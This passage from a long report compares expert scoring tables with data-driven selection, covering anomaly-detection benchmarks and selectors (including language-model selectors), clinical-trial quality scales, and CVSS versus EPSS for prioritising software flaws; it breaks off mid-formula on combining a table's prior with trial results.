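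In both studies, LOF was among the best methods on local anomalies and did worse than kNN on global ones. But the studies differ on the best method for each type, as *ADBench* favours LOF for local anomalies and kNN for global ones, while Bouman and colleagues favour kNN for local anomalies and isolation forests for global ones. These results support rating LOF higher for local anomalies than for global ones, but not giving it a precise score for either.

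CBLOF, which scores cases by their distance from large clusters, was the best unsupervised method in *ADBench* but the worst of the 32 methods that Bouman and colleagues tested, where its average AUC was 0.519. Their version that does not weight clusters by size averaged 0.741. The two teams may have run different versions under the same name, and a table with a single row for CBLOF would not show the difference.

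Some properties predict behaviour well. Unsupervised methods rely on anomalies being rare, so repeated anomalies should make them less accurate. When Han and colleagues included each anomaly six times, the median AUC of these methods fell by 16%, while the median for semi-supervised methods barely changed. A firm that expects to see the same fraud many times has good reason to give unsupervised methods a lower score.

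Benchmarks for time series, such as heartbeats or readings from machine sensors, have no overall winner either. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) compared 40 methods on 1,070 series from 40 data sets and found that simpler architectures and statistical methods often beat advanced neural networks. But neural networks showed promise on data with several variables, as did large pretrained models on anomalies at single points. A later benchmark, *TAB* (2025), covers 1,635 single-variable series and 29 data sets with several variables. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that surveys of the field all report that no detector suits every case.

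An author who fills in a table from older time-series results should first check how hard the tests were. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reports that one line of code could solve 316 of the 367 series in a popular benchmark from Yahoo. The constants in that line came from a search on each series, so it isn't a usable default, but the result shows that a good score on the benchmark means little. The choice of measure is also a problem. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 measures and identifies flawed evaluation as the cause of much of the uncertainty about which methods are best.

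### Label-free criteria

If no method always wins, a firm could run several on its own data and choose between them using signs of quality that need no labels. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven such strategies on 39 data sets. Each strategy had to pick one of 297 models, where a model is a detector with particular settings.

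Some strategies judge each model alone. One of them prefers models whose scores fall into two well-separated groups. Another, IREOS, checks whether the cases a model scores highly are easy to separate from the rest of the data. Other strategies prefer models that agree with the rest of the pool. The table gives the average precision of the chosen models and the best rank from which they did not differ significantly:

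| Way of choosing | Mean average precision | Comparable to the model ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.342 | 144th |
| Separation of scores | 0.354 | 127th |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 99th |
| Agreement with other models | 0.404 | 82nd |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 | 84th |

None of the strategies that judge each model on its own was significantly better than random choice. A model can separate high scores clearly from low ones and still give the high scores to the wrong cases. One of these strategies, IREOS, also took more than 16 days on the largest data set. Strategies based on agreement between models beat random choice, but they only matched an isolation forest, which a firm can run without training the other models. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the strategies would be useful in practice.

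At least one other type of detector beat the default, the isolation forest, on 28 of the 39 data sets, but the label-free criteria could not show which one.

Another way to test detection methods is to plant artificial anomalies in the data. *RAMSeS* (2026) describes a rival selector that combines this test with prediction error and agreement between models. The approach should work when the planted anomalies resemble the real ones, but a firm that knows what the real ones look like already has much of the information it needs to choose a method.

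### Learning from other people's labels

A firm without labels can use results from data sets that have them. In *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning*, Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu (2020) used this idea, which resembles feature-based selection in forecasting, to build a selector called MetaOD. They ran 302 models on labelled data sets and recorded how well each one did. They also measured features of each data set, such as its skewness and how a few fast detectors behaved on it.

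MetaOD then learns a short list of numbers for each data set and each model. For data set *i* and model *j*, the predicted performance is

*P*ᵢⱼ ≈ *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂ + … + *u*ᵢₖ*v*ⱼₖ

This is a scoring table in which no ratings or weights are set by hand. The *v*s act as a model's ratings on *k* unnamed properties, and the *u*s act as the weights of those properties for this data set. For a new data set, the program estimates the weights from that data set's features and picks the model with the highest weighted total.

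MetaOD's results depended on how closely the new data resembled its training data. Zhao and colleagues first used 100 data sets derived from 20 originals, so the training data always included sets closely related to the one being tested. MetaOD's mean average precision was 32% higher than that of an isolation forest and 59% higher than LOF's. On 62 unrelated data sets, it was significantly better than random choice and LOF, but not significantly better than the isolation forest. Its choices were comparable to the 4th best model in the first test and the 58th best in the second.

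A successor called ELECT judges how similar data sets are by how models behave on them instead of by general features of the data. It runs up to 50 models on the new data and looks for past data sets on which the same models seem to have performed in a similar order. *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2022) reports a test on 39 data sets with 297 models. ELECT's choices had an average rank of 90, compared with 99 for MetaOD and an expected 149 for random choice. The difference between ELECT and MetaOD was not significant.

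ELECT was significantly better than an isolation forest, so learned selection can beat a good default even on independent data sets. But the model it chose ranked only 90th on average. ELECT took about 47 seconds per data set. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) extends learned selection to neural-network detectors and saves training time by using a network that generates other networks' weights.

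Learned selectors have also worked on time series from one collection. *Automated Model Selection for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a program that chose among three detectors on 1,570 series. The program caught about 47% of anomalies, the same as the best single detector, HBOS, but it raised about 51 false alarms for every 100 anomalies in the data, compared with 79 for HBOS.

Automated selection has a much worse record across different kinds of series. *TSB-AutoAD* (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos, 2025) compared 20 automated methods and 70 variants on series from nine domains. Over half of the existing methods did not do significantly better than choosing a detector at random, and those that learned from other data sets failed on kinds of data missing from their training sets. *MSAD* (2025), which treats the choice as a classification problem, also stresses testing selectors on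 domains they were not trained on. A learned selector is therefore unlikely to help much if a firm's data are unlike the public collections.

*Retrieval Over Training* (2026) replaces the trained selector with a search for similar series. This avoids training a selector, but the firm still needs a labelled collection that includes series similar to its own.

### Averaging detectors

The evidence for averaging is mixed in detection, although it was often the safest choice in forecasting. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of all 302 models, the mean average precision on the related data sets was 0.138, below the isolation forest's 0.154. Averaging also had the worst average rank of the approaches they compared. Ma and colleagues built averages that favoured the more trusted models, but these did no better than picking one model.

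Forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low, whereas a detector suited to the wrong type of anomaly mostly adds noise to the ranking. A pool of 302 models contains many such detectors. In *TSB-AutoAD*, by contrast, plain averaging was accurate but took a lot of computation, since the firm has to run every detector. Liu and colleagues suggest averaging a selected few to reduce the computation.

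### Language models that choose from descriptions

A language model can choose a detector from written descriptions, which needs no record of past results. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *PyOD 2*, built such a selector into a widely used software library. The system extracts each detector's strengths and weaknesses from its paper and code, for example "effective in high-dimensional data" or "computationally heavy". It then calculates statistics for the user's data, and a language model turns them into tags such as "noisy features". Each detector receives the score

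*S* = similarity(strengths, tags) − penalty(weaknesses, tags)

The language model makes the final choice among the detectors that score above a threshold. In effect, the system writes a scoring table for each new data set. The cells still hold judgements drawn from written descriptions, and adding them up raises the same problems as it does in a table made by hand.

Chen and colleagues tested the selector on 17 data sets with 10 neural-network detectors. They ranked five approaches by AUC on each data set, with these averages:

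| Approach | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Selector | 2.41 |
| Selector with a user's notes about the data | 2.47 |
| Always an autoencoder | 2.65 |
| Always LUNAR | 3.41 |
| Average performance of all 10 detectors | 4.06 |

An autoencoder compresses the data and flags cases it cannot reconstruct well, and LUNAR is a neural network that learns from distances to nearest neighbours. The selector clearly beat the average detector, but its lead over always using an autoencoder was only four rank places in total over 17 data sets. Chen and colleagues report no significance test, and ranks don't show the size of each win. The selector may also have been choosing among the wrong methods, because the candidates excluded isolation forests and kNN, both of which had higher average AUCs than autoencoders and LUNAR in Bouman and colleagues' study.

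In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) set a similar task for detecting anomalies in text, such as spam among ordinary messages. The 16 candidates paired each of eight detectors with each of two ways of turning text into numbers, one from BERT and one from OpenAI. Four language models read the abstract of each detector's paper and a description of the data set, with examples of normal and anomalous texts. Each model chose a candidate five times for each of five data sets.

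The next table averages the AUC of their choices over the five data sets. Yang and colleagues also asked each model to choose five times without any descriptions, and the last column shows how those choices would have performed on average:

| Way of choosing | With descriptions | Without descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.707 | 0.762 |
| o1 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
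| o3-mini | 0.595 | 0.612 |
| Random choice | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Always LUNAR with OpenAI's text representation | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| Best candidate for each data set | 0.850 | 0.850 |

Two of the models did much better than random choice, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of strong potential. But always using LUNAR would have been far better than using any of the models. A firm that chose the method with the highest average AUC on any four of the data sets would have picked LUNAR for the fifth. However, it would have needed labels for those four.

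The averages suggest that the descriptions worsened all four models' choices, although Yang and colleagues thought they generally improved them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, chose LUNAR three times out of five without descriptions. With them, it chose ECOD, a simpler statistical method with an average AUC of 0.678, 16 times out of 25. Five choices per model without descriptions are too few to prove that the descriptions did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

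The models also recommended some detectors repeatedly. With descriptions, o1 chose DeepSVDD 11 times out of 25, although its average AUC of 0.533 was barely above chance. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 frequently recommended the same detector whatever the data. Yang and colleagues warn that models may favour methods that are well known or appeared often in their training data. The reasons given were often generic too, such as "effective for high-dimensional data", which is true of many methods and does not explain why one suits a particular data set. People who write scoring tables can make the same mistakes.

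These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may choose better. For text, a firm may not need to choose a detector. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the anomalies itself, telling it only the names of the normal categories. Its average AUC was 0.877, higher than picking the best candidate detector for each data set would have achieved, but running a language model on every message costs more.

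Later work uses language models to write or improve detectors. The system in *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) writes code to strengthen an existing detector. The added code raised an isolation forest's score from 0.53 to 1.00 on one data set but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.87 on another, so a firm without labels could not tell whether the change had helped.

In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), a language model repeatedly edits one short program for detecting anomalies in time series. Two detectors made this way took more first places on Liu and Paparrizos's benchmark than any classical, neural-network or pretrained detector, on every measure reported. They were also competitive on *TAB*. Counts of first places don't show how large the leads were, but a firm could adopt one of these programs as its default without rating or choosing among dozens of methods.

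## Expert scoring systems in long use, checked against outcomes

Weber ranked forecasting methods by their total scores but did not compare the ranking with the methods' later errors. Researchers in two other fields have checked hand-assigned scores against outcomes after years of use. Medical reviewers used such scores to decide which clinical trial results to trust, and computer security teams used them to decide which software flaws to fix first.

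### Quality scales for clinical trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of the same treatment. Reviewers read each trial's published methods to judge how well it was run. They check whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, which makes the groups similar at the start. They also check for blinding, which means that patients, doctors or the people who measure the results don't know who received which treatment, so their hopes are less likely to affect the outcome. Finally, they check whether the trial accounts for patients who dropped out.

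A quality scale adds up points for features of a trial's design and reporting. The Jadad scale, for example, gives up to two points for randomisation, up to two for blinding and one for describing dropouts. Reviewers may use the total to decide how much to trust a trial, excluding those below a cut-off or giving them less weight.

By 1995 Moher and colleagues had collected 25 of these scales. According to the University of Bristol slides *Investigating and dealing with bias*, the scales had 3 to 34 items and often did not define quality. Their designers said most items came from "accepted criteria".

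In 1999 Jüni and colleagues applied 25 scales to the same 17 trials. The trials compared low-molecular-weight heparin, a newer form of a blood-thinning drug, with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. If poorly run trials exaggerate benefits, the newer drug should look better in low-quality trials than in high-quality ones. The scales disagreed about this:

| Where the newer drug looked better | Number of scales |
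|---|---|
| Only in low-quality trials | 6 |
| Only in high-quality trials | 7 |
| Similar in both | 12 |

Depending on the scale, the trials rated as high-quality showed from 10% to 37% fewer clots with the newer drug, and the smaller difference could easily have been due to chance. The choice of scale could therefore decide whether a reviewer who relied on high-quality trials thought the newer drug was better. Across the 17 trials, total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the benefit.

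Jüni and colleagues also tested three properties separately. They found no significant association for dropouts or for allocation concealment (hiding the next patient's assignment from the staff who enrol patients). Trials in which the people measuring the results knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, but the plausible range was 1% to 57% and the *p*-value was 0.046. If none of the three properties mattered, at least one of three independent tests would give a result this strong about 13% of the time.

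The scales disagreed partly because they gave points for different things. The University of Helsinki's *Quality of studies included* points out that many scales included items that have little to do with whether a result is valid. One such item is whether the researchers calculated in advance how many patients they needed.

A single point can also decide whether a trial is rated high quality. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on the Efficacy of Puerarin Injection* used two scales on 17 trials of a treatment for angina, a type of chest pain. Three trials were rated high quality on the Jadad scale and seven on the other, but none on both. On each scale, the trials' scores differed on only one item, by one point. None of the 17 trials earned any Jadad points for blinding, including the three rated high quality on that scale.

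Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, objected that Jüni's collection of scales was out of date. They had developed their own scale in 1990 and since revised it. The objection is fair, but a revised scale would need a new test before anyone could assume it was better.

### The case against summary scores

In 1994, the epidemiologist Greenland called quality scoring perhaps "the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". He objected that a total score mixes facts about a trial with arbitrary judgements about how much they matter, which can hide why trials disagree.

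In 2001 Greenland and O'Rourke also showed that weighting trials by quality biases the estimates, even if quality is a single property that a score captures. This bias is worth accepting only if the weighting reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

Suppose a treatment cuts a risk by 10 percentage points. A small, sound trial estimates this correctly on average, with a standard error of 4 points. A larger, flawed trial has a standard error of 2 points, but its estimates average 20 points. If a reviewer gives the sound trial two thirds of the weight, the combined estimate averages 13.3 points.

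The expected squared error is 16 for the sound trial alone and 18.7 for the combination (7.6 from random error plus 11.1 from bias). If the flaw exaggerated the benefit by only 3 points, the combination's expected squared error would be 8.6, and the weighting would be worthwhile. The two approaches break even when the exaggeration is about 8.7 points. A reviewer therefore needs to know the size of the bias to choose good weights, but a quality score doesn't measure it.

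Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to keep the properties separate and estimate how the results change with each. They accepted a limited role for quality scores, but only if analysts rebuilt them to correlate as closely as possible with bias, which in this report's terms would mean fitting the weights.

Their approach requires a lot of data. O'Rourke wrote on Andrew Gelman's blog that nobody had seemed willing to share a suitable data set for trying it (*What am I missing and what will this paper likely lead researchers to think and do?*, 2017).

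Doi defends quality scores and complains that conventional meta-analyses ignore trial quality. He points out that earlier critics had judged scores by how well they tracked both the size and the direction of bias. A score that does not do both could still be useful if it identified the less reliable trials, but the 25 scales often disagreed about which trials those were.

### How much blinding shifts results

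Researchers have since compared trials with and without a given property across many meta-analyses. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) tested individual items from published scales. In its 276 trials, neither double blinding nor allocation concealment was associated with the size of the treatment effect, according to the Helsinki page.

In 2020 Moustgaard and colleagues published MetaBLIND, which covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. They found no average difference in estimated benefit between trials with and without blinding of patients, healthcare providers or the people assessing the results.

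But some of their estimates were very imprecise. For outcomes that patients reported themselves, the odds ratio (the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other) in trials that didn't blind patients was 0.91 times that in trials that did, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 1.34. Lack of blinding could therefore have exaggerated the benefit considerably or understated it.

Other studies did find effects. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* covered 224 trials of oral health treatments. Without blinding of both patients and assessors, the effect size was 0.19 larger (plausible range 0.06 to 0.32), on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

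Blinding also affects estimates of side effects. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared trials within 20 meta-analyses. The odds ratio for harm was 32% lower in trials where participants were not blinded than in trials where they were. If a blinded trial found that a drug raised the odds of a side effect by 50%, a similar trial without blinding would typically find almost no increase.

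*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence on blinding as inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences in the effect of blinding, which should matter more for pain than for deaths and may differ between benefits and harms. If so, giving blinding the same number of points in every trial would be wrong for many of them. Trials without blinding may also differ from blinded trials in other ways, which makes the effect of blinding hard to isolate.

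### From sums to separate judgements

Reviewers for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, now assess the risk of bias instead of adding up quality points. They judge separately whether bias could have come from the assignment of patients, knowledge of which treatment they received, measurement of the outcome, missing data or selective reporting.

The current version of Cochrane's tool, RoB 2, dates from 2019. Reviewers rate each of five sources of bias as low risk, some concerns or high risk. A high risk from any one source makes the overall risk high, so a trial cannot make up for a serious flaw by doing well elsewhere, as it could if the ratings were added up. The ratings are still expert judgements, but readers can see which flaw caused a poor rating.

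Some reviewers still add up item scores to rate the quality of trials. *Effect of electronic health (eHealth) on quality of life in women*, a review of breast cancer trials, reports both Cochrane's separate judgements and a total Jadad score. *Efficacy and safety of adding immune checkpoint inhibitors to standard chemotherapy*, a 2026 meta-analysis of cervical cancer trials, classifies trials as high quality if they score at least 4 on a modified Jadad scale.

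### How CVSS scores a software flaw

Security teams have more outcome data than trial reviewers, because sensors around the world record attempts to exploit known software flaws. The teams also face far more flaws than they can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), written by the developers of a rival scoring system, reports that 25,068 new flaws were published in 2022. Companies typically fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws each month.

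The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used way to rate software security flaws, gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The main score in version 3 depends on eight ratings. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one records whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

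Experts chose the formula for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's base score to match their own opinions. According to Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, the maintainers first sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels and set a target range of scores for each level. They then wrote an equation to put the flaws in the right ranges, and checked its results on some of the other combinations of ratings among the 2,592 possible.

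The formula, as set out by Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, multiplies the four ratings of how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

If the damage stays within the flawed component, the impact is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

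where *C*, *I* and *A* are the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

Each rating has a fixed numerical value, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. For example, a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the internet, without an account or any action by a user, gets 0.85 for network access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction. Its exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the flaw gives the attacker complete control of a program, damage is high on all three measures, each with a value of 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The two scores add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

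If a user first had to open a file, the value for user interaction would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. At the other extreme, a flaw that required physical access, a complex attack, high privileges and a user's help would have an exploitability of only 0.12, but with the same damage it would still score 6.0. The formula multiplies the exploitability ratings, so each one can limit the effect of the others, but it adds impact, so even a flaw that is almost impossible to exploit can score fairly high.

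Mell and colleagues tested how well the formula represents its maintainers' views. Twelve experts compared 66 combinations of ratings that cover 90% of published flaws. The official scores differed by an average of 0.13 points, and at most 0.40, from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgements. The formula reproduces expert opinion well, but Mell and colleagues did not compare the scores with attacks or damage.

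CVSS version 4 still relies on expert judgement. Its designers sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them, according to the user guide reproduced by CISO2CISO (*cvss v40 user guide*, 2023). They used these comparisons to order the groups by severity.

People also disagree about the ratings that go into the formula. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, in which users rated the same flaw differently and some changed their own ratings over time.

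### EPSS and observed attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers fitted it to records of past attacks. The first version was a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability, with 16 variables, and was simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Version 3 used boosted trees and 1,477 variables, including published attack code, social media mentions and CVSS ratings.

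Jacobs and colleagues compare the systems by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a strategy would fix, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploit. If attackers exploit 150 flaws in all, and a strategy fixes 100 flaws that include 60 of those, its coverage is 40% (60 of 150) and its efficiency is 60% (60 of 100).

They fitted version 3 to data up to October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December:

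| Which flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2, 0.037 or higher | 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS 9.7 or higher | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| EPSS version 1, 0.2 or higher | 2.9% | 31.1% | 43% |
| CVSS 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% | – |
| EPSS version 3, 0.088 or higher | 7.3% | 82% | – |
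| Any flaw with an attack in Metasploit | 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

In one comparison where each system selected the same number of flaws to fix, EPSS version 3 covered nearly three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS. Fixing everything CVSS rated 7 or higher meant fixing 58% of all flaws, and it covered 82% of the exploited ones. Fixing a random 58% would have covered about 58% of them, so CVSS was only a modest improvement on chance at that cutoff.

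Even the first version of EPSS matched the coverage of fixing every flaw that CVSS scored 9.7 or higher, with about a fifth of the effort. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reported a smaller gain in an earlier test on a different sample. Fixing every flaw that CVSS scored 7 or higher meant fixing 2,773 flaws, and a team using EPSS could get the same coverage by fixing 1,091.

Selecting flaws by one well-chosen property also worked well. Fixing only those that Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks, can exploit had an efficiency of 60.5%. This rule is a useful default for a small team, although it misses most attacks.

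The efficiency figures make CVSS look somewhat worse than it should, because the two systems were probably tested on different sets of flaws. The coverage, effort and efficiency figures imply that attackers exploited about 2.7% of the flaws in the CVSS test and about 4% in the EPSS test. At a 4% rate, CVSS's 33.5% coverage and 15% effort would give an efficiency of about 9%, still far below EPSS's 24.1%.

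The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the weights, because EPSS uses information that CVSS lacks. Published attack code contributed more to EPSS scores than any other type of variable. Researchers would have to fit new weights to CVSS's eight ratings and test them on later attacks to isolate the effect.

EPSS needs regular refitting. In Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, one of the EPSS developers says that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years. A team that fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher would fix 50.7% of all flaws and cover 74.6% of the exploited ones. With version 4, released in March 2025, the team could get the same coverage by fixing about 6% of all flaws.

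EPSS version 5, the latest, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

### Tests by other researchers

EPSS's developers ran the tests above, mostly using the same kind of attack records they had used to build it. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used a different outcome, whether a flaw entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after its publication and selected the top 5% by each system. They counted how many of the selected flaws entered the catalogue in the next 180 days, excluding flaws already in it.

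| Flaws published | Eligible | Selected by each system | Later entered KEV | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January–March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 exploited flaws in the first period and fewer than one of the 11 in the second. EPSS did much better than CVSS in the first period. The second period had too few exploited flaws to show which system was better. Both tests used version 4, not version 5.

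Martinuz and Ceravolo filled most places on the CVSS lists by breaking ties, choosing the flaws published first. In 2025, 3,743 flaws with a score of exactly 9.8 were tied for 1,678 places. The formula makes such ties likely because it gives 9.8 to every flaw that has the worst rating on the first seven properties and whose damage cannot spread. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised CVSS's count from 5 to 9, still below 16. In early 2026, the count could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on the choice, so breaking ties differently could have reversed the result.

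CVSS scores also depend on who supplies the ratings. A week after publication, the flaw CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9, based on ratings from an organisation other than the National Vulnerability Database. By day 30 the database had supplied its own ratings, which gave 8.8, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Changing only the rating for whether damage can spread is enough to produce this 1.1-point gap. The flaw's EPSS score had meanwhile risen from 0.035 to 0.638, and the flaw entered the KEV catalogue in March 2026.

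In an independent test, EPSS found 40% of the later KEV entries in 2025, compared with 74.6% coverage in its developers' test at a similar level of effort. The independent test was harder because it used only new flaws, excluded those already known to be exploited, and had a forecast window of up to six months. More than half of the KEV entries in each period were on neither list.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) were more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Of the 13 flaws in the KEV catalogue, 12 had a CVSS score of at least 7. Nine of the 13 had an EPSS probability below 10%, three had no EPSS score, and only one was rated highly by EPSS.

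CVSS gave a score of at least 7 to more than half of the 600 flaws, and fewer than 4% of those were in the catalogue of known exploited flaws. EPSS put only four flaws in its three highest occupied ranges, and one of them was in the catalogue. In this sample, CVSS had far better coverage than EPSS but lower efficiency.

Koscinski and colleagues also checked 1,226 KEV entries and found that only 19.9% had ever reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before they were listed. That threshold is high, because few flaws have an even chance of being attacked in a given month. Jacobs and colleagues reached 82% coverage with a threshold of only 0.088. A more serious problem is that 22.4% of the entries had no EPSS score before they were listed, so teams had no score to act on.

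### Severity and likelihood

Defenders of CVSS can reply that these tests judge it on something it doesn't try to predict. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, explains that the main CVSS score measures severity and that teams should not use it alone to assess risk. Version 4 also has ratings for current threats and for the importance of the affected system, but only the organisation at risk can supply them, which takes time and money.

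The reply is correct but incomplete, because a team needs both likelihood and damage to rank flaws by expected loss. A flaw with a 2% chance of causing $1 million in damage has an expected loss of $20,000, while one with a 20% chance of causing $50,000 in damage has an expected loss of $10,000. EPSS alone would rank the second flaw higher.

But many teams use CVSS alone to decide what to fix, and the tests show that this wastes effort if the aim is to stop attacks. CVSS severity scores match expert opinion, but the studies described here don't show that they predict damage. Testing that would require comparing the scores with losses from real attacks.

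Some newer approaches combine the two kinds of information. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) uses the KEV catalogue, EPSS and CVSS together. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the total with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the decision depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much control they gain, whether they can automate the attack, and how much harm it could do to the organisation's mission and the public.

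SSVC has no weights to set, but its results can depend heavily on one judgement. In Koscinski and colleagues' study, all 13 exploited flaws fell into the top category when the researchers assumed high harm to the mission and the public, and none did when they assumed low harm.

### Missing attacks and changing attackers

EPSS is trained only on detected attacks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sensors detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise. The sensors are also mainly at the edges of company networks, where they are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. Some detected activity may come from researchers rather than criminals. Outsiders cannot fully check EPSS because, as Koscinski and colleagues point out, its data and code are not public.

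Missing data can matter a great deal to a particular organisation. Hellsten and colleagues compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers hit in 2015. EPSS gave very low probabilities to flaws in substation equipment. They attribute this to the difficulty of making money from attacks on such equipment. A low probability may be right for attacks by the average criminal but wrong for a power company that a hostile state is targeting.

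The KEV catalogue is also incomplete, because it includes only flaws that affect systems used by the American government or critical infrastructure and that have an available remedy. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, report that it held 1,228 flaws in December 2024, or 0.5% of all published ones, while an earlier study found that attackers exploit about 5%. A system could therefore look worse in a KEV test because it correctly predicted attacks on flaws that the catalogue omits.

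Mell and Spring also argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, because the designers of EPSS left past exploitation out of the model. Version 3 did have some of this information, since it used the KEV catalogue as an input. Mell and Spring suggest giving every flaw in the catalogue a probability of 1, and using past EPSS scores to estimate which other flaws attackers have probably exploited. They had no suitable data to test these estimates.

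Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* replies that this confuses past exploitation with future exploitation. A flaw that attackers used five years ago isn't certain to be used next month. But a team may reasonably choose to fix every flaw with a history of attacks, and Mell and Spring say their proposal changes the goal to that.

Attackers might also start using flaws with low EPSS scores more often if most companies ignore those flaws. Jacobs and colleagues considered this possible but knew of no evidence that it had happened by 2023. Regular refitting would help a model catch up with such a change, but only after some attacks had succeeded.

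### How far the comparison with method tables goes

Trial scales are the closest parallel to the accuracy column of a method table. In both, experts list sensible properties and assume that a higher total means more trustworthy results. This assumption can fail even when most of the properties are reasonable, as it did for the trial scales. A firm should also try more than one plausible table, because which trials were rated high-quality changed from scale to scale. If the recommended method likewise changes from table to table, the recommendation depends more on the table's author than on the methods.

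CVSS is closer to a table that mixes accuracy with cost and ease of use. Its total accurately reflects its designers' idea of severity but predicts attacks poorly. A method table can also reflect what managers value and still recommend a method with large forecast errors. Whoever writes a table should therefore state what a high total is supposed to predict, so that others know which outcomes to check it against.

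These fields had better inputs than most method tables do. A reviewer rates a particular trial after reading its report, and a security analyst rates a particular flaw, but the ratings in a method table are often for methods in general. Method tables are therefore at least as likely to give results as poor as those of the trial scales.

A forecasting firm can check its table against its own sales, while medical reviewers rarely know a treatment's true effect and can only compare the results of different kinds of trial. A fraud-detection firm's position is more like that of EPSS's developers.

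EPSS is also an unusually favourable case for fitted models because by 2022 its developers had 6.4 million records of attacks on 12,243 flaws. Few firms have comparable data for choosing a forecasting method. A firm with only a few dozen past cases can learn more from the success of the Metasploit rule, which needs no fitted weights and uses one property closely tied to the outcome.

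## Using expert scores as a starting point that data can correct

A firm with only a few past cases can use both its scoring table and its data. It can treat the table's scores as a prior, meaning an estimate made before seeing the results, and then use the results to revise it.

### Combining a table with a trial

Suppose the table implies that method A's error is 10 percentage points lower than method B's, and the firm gives this estimate a standard deviation of 10 points. It then runs both methods on past data and finds that B is better by 5 points, with a standard error of 10. If *m* is the table's estimate, *s* its standard deviation, *x* the trial's result and *e* its standard error, the combined estimate is

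(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

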